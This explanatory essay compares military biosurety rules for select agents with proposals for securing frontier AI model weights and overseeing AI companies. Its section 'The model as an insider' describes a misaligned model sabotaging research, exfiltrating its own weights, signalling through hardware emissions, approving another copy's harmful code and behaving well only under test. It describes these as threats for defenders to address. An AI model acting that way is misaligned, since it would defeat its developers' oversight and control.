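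The case of ten enclaves shows why the number of copies matters even when each copy has its own limit. This theft would be difficult because the thief would have to compromise all ten. Compression would also be difficult, since the thief would need to run unapproved software in the enclave. In every case, the data would only reach the company's internal network, and the thief would still have to get it out.

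A low limit also restricts legitimate work. If a token takes about 4 bytes, a limit of 10 kilobytes per second allows about 2,500 tokens per second, which fifty AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each would use up. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. They acknowledge that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the necessary output.

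### What the limit leaves open

A bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone from carrying away a drive or a chip. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips are meant to make stolen hardware useless, but the encryption key then needs as much protection as the weights. The key is the closest digital equivalent to a trace of anthrax, because a thief with that tiny amount of data can recover everything on a stolen drive. This is a good reason to keep keys in protected hardware and to require two people for any operation on them.

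Training methods are also small enough to pass through the limit, and a researcher can remember the most valuable ones. Thiergart and colleagues count such research among the assets to protect. Much of it takes place outside the enclaves, so they rely mainly on the isolated network, secure rooms and staff vetting to protect it. A competitor can sometimes do without the weights and the methods by training its own model on a stolen collection of the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. The draft therefore treats a model's outputs as sensitive too.

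The arrangement would burden companies that train one model at several sites. The computers in such a training run have to exchange large updates frequently, but each enclave must stay within a single facility and cannot connect directly to another. Anything over the size limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, could exchange updates by drive once a day. They concede that training across sites may be infeasible and leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a major state.

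Companies could not serve the public from this network, because it has no outside connections. The draft is mainly for a company whose most capable models do AI research internally. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need a different and probably weaker arrangement.

### The model as an insider

Biosafety has no close counterpart for weights that are only a file someone might steal, because a file cannot infect the person who handles it. But a running model can act, which creates a containment problem that biosafety was not designed to solve. A pathogen has no aims and escapes only when people make mistakes or release it. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might look for a way out and plan around the barriers, and it would already be inside the enclave doing legitimate work.

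Thiergart and colleagues recognize a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy its own weights to the outside. Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for this threat. They argue that defenses against foreign states overlap substantially with those needed against a misaligned model, and they expect later versions to address the threat more directly.

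Much of this overlap is convincing. The bandwidth limit applies to a model as well as to a human thief. AI-written experiments have to run in confined environments outside the enclaves, where they cannot reach the weights. Electromagnetic shielding also helps, because an advanced model might be able to send a hidden message by varying its hardware's emissions.

Sabotage is harder to contain, because a false research result takes up no more bandwidth than a true one. Code signing also depends on who reviews the code. If a company used a model as the reviewer, a misaligned model could approve a harmful program written by another copy of itself. A second AI reviewer would add little protection if it shared the same flaw, just as a second person adds little if the two are conspiring.

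*I'm Sorry Dave* extends personnel security methods to AI systems in general terms. These methods may in some ways be easier to apply to a model than to a person. A company can record everything the model writes, test it in thousands of staged situations and suspend it immediately. Screening is harder, because a model has no life outside work for an investigator to examine, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

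## Command, inspection and enforcement

The commander or civilian director of a military laboratory is responsible for the select agents it holds. That person approves the security plan, reviews it every year, and decides which remaining risks to accept. Under AR 50-1, a surety officer ran the program from day to day. The Department of Defense's current rules, issued in 2020, require every laboratory with Tier 1 agents to appoint a security officer.

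Federal law also requires each laboratory to register with a regulator outside the military, the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. Each laboratory must have a "responsible official" who reports directly to that program. Nobody gets access to Tier 1 agents unless both this official and the certifying official agree. The separation is imperfect, because the commander appoints the responsible official and can usually overturn the certifying official's decisions. Still, a commander who wants to staff a project quickly needs the consent of someone who also answers to an outside regulator.

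The Army's Inspector General leads a joint military inspection team. Civilian regulators also conduct inspections, which the military tries to combine with its own.

### Reporting a loss

Once the responsible official reasonably suspects the theft, loss or release of a select agent, or an exposure to one, the laboratory must immediately contact the civilian regulator by telephone, fax or email. It must then send further details within 24 hours and a full written report within 7 days. These requirements apply even if staff have since found the agent. If the agent is in Tier 1, the laboratory must also follow the FBI's procedure for reporting thefts and suspicious activity. After a theft or loss, federal regulations also require an inventory of all the select agents under the control of the scientist concerned.

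A separate report goes up the military chain of command and covers attempted as well as successful thefts. The previous version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT)* (2016), also required a call to a national military operations center within an hour of confirming an incident, and required reports of unexplained surpluses. The 2020 version drops both requirements, although a commander may still report a surplus that seems serious. A surplus of four vials led to the search of Fort Detrick's freezers in 2009.

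The low threshold for reporting would suit model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company might notice only an unexplained transfer or an administrator logging in at an odd hour, and might never learn whether anyone had stolen the weights. A duty to report only confirmed thefts would miss most such cases.

The current rules also partly close the gap in reporting removals that the Defense Science Board identified in 2009. When a laboratory ends a person's access, the responsible official must now immediately notify the civilian regulator and give the reasons.

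### The rules now in force

The 2008 edition of the U.S. Army's AR 50-1 is inactive. A related Army regulation, AR 190-17, is active, and its latest edition is *Biological Select Agents and Toxins Security Program* (2019). The Army first issued AR 190-17 in 2006, two years before AR 50-1, and its stated purpose is security, whereas AR 50-1 also covered safe operation, so it is not a simple replacement. Defense Department-wide rules now govern much of biosurety, including the BPRP. For example, the U.S. Navy's *Security Standards and Processes for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* implements the department's 2020 instruction.

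This shift followed the discovery in 2015 that Dugway Proving Ground had shipped live anthrax. That July, a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the Secretary of the Army "executive agent" for biosafety, a role that allows the Army to act for the whole Department of Defense and assign tasks to the other services. A second memorandum extended the role to biosecurity in January 2017. The department's *DoD Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT) Biosafety and Biosecurity Program* (2019) replaced both memoranda. It delegated the role to the Army's Surgeon General and required a dedicated program office to track every inspection result, arrange joint inspections with the civilian regulators, and set up a scientific panel to review laboratory procedures.

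The screening rules also changed. The 2016 instruction applied the BPRP only to people with access to Tier 1 agents and kept fixed periods for past drug offenses. The 2020 edition replaced those periods with the government's general security clearance standards and requires eligibility for a Secret clearance. It allows but does not require laboratories to read a candidate's background investigation, so the department has only partly adopted the Defense Science Board's advice that certifying officials should read the results themselves.

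The military services need approval from an assistant secretary of defense to add tougher security requirements, except during emergencies and periods of increased threat. A laboratory that cannot meet a requirement can get a waiver for up to a year, with one extension of up to another year, but must make up for any added risk in the meantime. Permanent exceptions need the assistant secretary's approval.

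### Whether the oversight worked

The Army's investigation of the anthrax shipments produced 35 recommendations. By March 2018 the Defense Department reported that it had carried out 18 and was working on the other 17, but it had no way to measure whether any of them made laboratories safer, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Followup Evaluation of Report DODIG-2016-078* (2020) found a similar problem. The Inspector General had made 13 recommendations in 2016 and closed them in February 2019, a month after the department issued its new directive, but the follow-up concluded that four should have stayed open. The Army had not developed training for its laboratory inspectors, relying on their experience and on existing courses. The program office had not conducted standardized oversight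 of the department's five registered laboratories, because the senior official then overseeing it had directed its staff to concentrate on advising, assisting and advocating for the laboratories. The Army agreed to correct this, and the office began entering inspection results going back to 2016 in a database.

An office that exists to help laboratories may be reluctant to find fault with them. Any government body that both advised AI companies on security and judged their security would have the same conflict of interest.

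### Stopping the work

The CDC can stop a laboratory's work by suspending its registration, and in July 2019 it did this to USAMRIID, the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. A flood the previous year had disabled the steam plant that sterilized the institute's wastewater, and inspectors found problems with the chemical system replacing it and with how staff followed containment procedures. The institute resumed limited work in November and regained its full registration in the spring of 2020. The Army's program office was responsible for overseeing the institute throughout this period, but the order to stop came from the CDC, a civilian agency.

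The military itself can also stop work, sometimes for much longer. In July 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense barred all of the department's registered laboratories from producing, handling, testing or shipping anthrax. The department's Inspector General reports that most of them waited two years for permission to resume. Restrictions at Dugway lasted until 12 June 2020, almost five years after the moratorium began. Stoppages this long delay defensive research, including work on detection and medical countermeasures.

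The routine cost of surety is harder to establish. The Defense Science Board said in 2009 that safety and security required substantial investment that research programs could not afford, but its summary gave no total. The Board found inspections necessary but burdensome, because there were too many, they followed different guidelines, and some inspectors lacked expertise. It wanted a single expert team to inspect all military laboratories. The later rules on joint inspections move toward this, although the lack of inspector training in 2020 suggests the complaint about expertise was still partly justified.

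The Board also thought that security money should not come out of research budgets. The 2019 directive gives the program office its own line in the defense budget. A private AI company has no equivalent, so spending on guarding weights reduces what it can spend on training models, unless it can raise prices or find more investment.

### Four ways to oversee AI companies

An AI company's chief executive can order strict security, as a commander can, but no superior officer will intervene if the executive doesn't. The company also needs no federal registration to hold a frontier model's weights, so there is no registration for a regulator to suspend. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes in other industries and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a regime needs a capable lead organization, clear requirements, a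 way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, more firms left gaps in their security.

They then outlined four models for AI. The ratings in the table are their own judgments about regimes that do not yet exist.

| Model | Who would run it | Who would have to comply | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce | All developers of high-risk models | Suspension of operations | High | High |
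| Authorization for federal use | The General Services Administration | Developers that sell to the government | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Developers that join | Public loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The companies themselves | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The government-enforced model most closely resembles the select agent rules. Developers would register their AI models, submit security plans and undergo inspections, and government teams would try to break into the developers' systems. Mitch and colleagues consider it the most likely of the four to produce defenses against foreign states. But it needs an act of Congress, and strict requirements could slow innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

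Authorization for federal use would rely on the government's power as a customer and could build on the existing program for approving cloud services. Companies could decline to take part if they found the terms too onerous, but this means strict terms would drive some developers away. Authorization would also not cover a company that kept its most capable model for internal research and sold nothing to the government, although the SL5 Standard is mainly meant to protect that kind of model.

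Certification by an industry consortium would draw on the companies' technical knowledge, and companies might take the rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. Outside assessors would audit members, and a public registry would list those that passed. But companies would join mostly for the sake of their reputations, so the consortium would be tempted to set a standard that every important developer could already meet.

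Under the last approach, companies would choose their own security practices, and the government would share intelligence, test their defenses and help vet their staff. This would impose no burden and could start soonest, because it needs no new law or organization. But it would do little to secure a company that declined the help, and a thief needs only one company with a capable model and poor security.

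Mitch and colleagues do not say which of the four models is best. They argue that the choice should depend on how dangerous AI is likely to become and on whether market pressure will make companies protect it. For weights that a hostile state could use to cause a catastrophe, their ratings favor the government-enforced model, because the other three let a developer opt out.

### What American law requires so far

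Federal policy in 2026 is closest to the self-regulation model. A presidential memorandum in June offered AI companies help with vetting their staff, and federal review of new models before release is voluntary. On 12 June the government also used its export-control powers in a letter to Anthropic. The letter applied only to that company and was withdrawn on 30 June, so it gives other companies little basis for planning.

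State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which must cover how they secure unreleased weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company could lose its most capable model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty under that provision to tell anyone. A laboratory, by contrast, must immediately report a suspected loss of anthrax.

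New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The audits could matter more for security than the reporting deadlines, because an auditor can find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

### Whether companies need the government

In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach Security Level 5. The SL5 Task Force has tried to show how far a private company could get, but it leaves open whether private vetting can substitute for security clearances. Part of this dispute comes from confusing government help with government authority. A company may need the government to share intelligence about foreign spies, run background investigations and provide skilled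 attackers to test its defenses, but it could get all of this under a voluntary arrangement.

The argument for authority is that Level 5 would be expensive and would slow research, so a company that adopted it alone could fall behind rivals that did not. A rule binding every leading US developer would remove that disadvantage among them, but not against developers abroad.

Opponents fear that government control would exclude foreign researchers, and the military's rules partly support that fear. People must now be eligible for a Secret clearance to have unescorted access to Tier 1 agents, and US clearances are normally open only to citizens. In 2016 the Department of Defense allowed foreign nationals to apply for a more limited authorization, and the current rules allow them escorted access. These arrangements may work for a few visiting scientists, but an AI company could not escort a large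 part of its research staff. It could instead apply the strictest vetting only to the few people who can move or copy the weights.

The other fear is that authority over weights would concentrate power. An agency able to suspend any leading developer could favor one company over another, or press for access to the models for its own purposes. Expensive requirements could also entrench the largest companies, which can best afford them. Biosurety divides authority, which offers some protection against an agency misusing its power. The military owns the laboratories and uses their research, but civilian agencies outside the Defense Department register the laboratories and can close them. A similar division for AI would keep the power to inspect and suspend developers away from the military and intelligence agencies that want to use their models.
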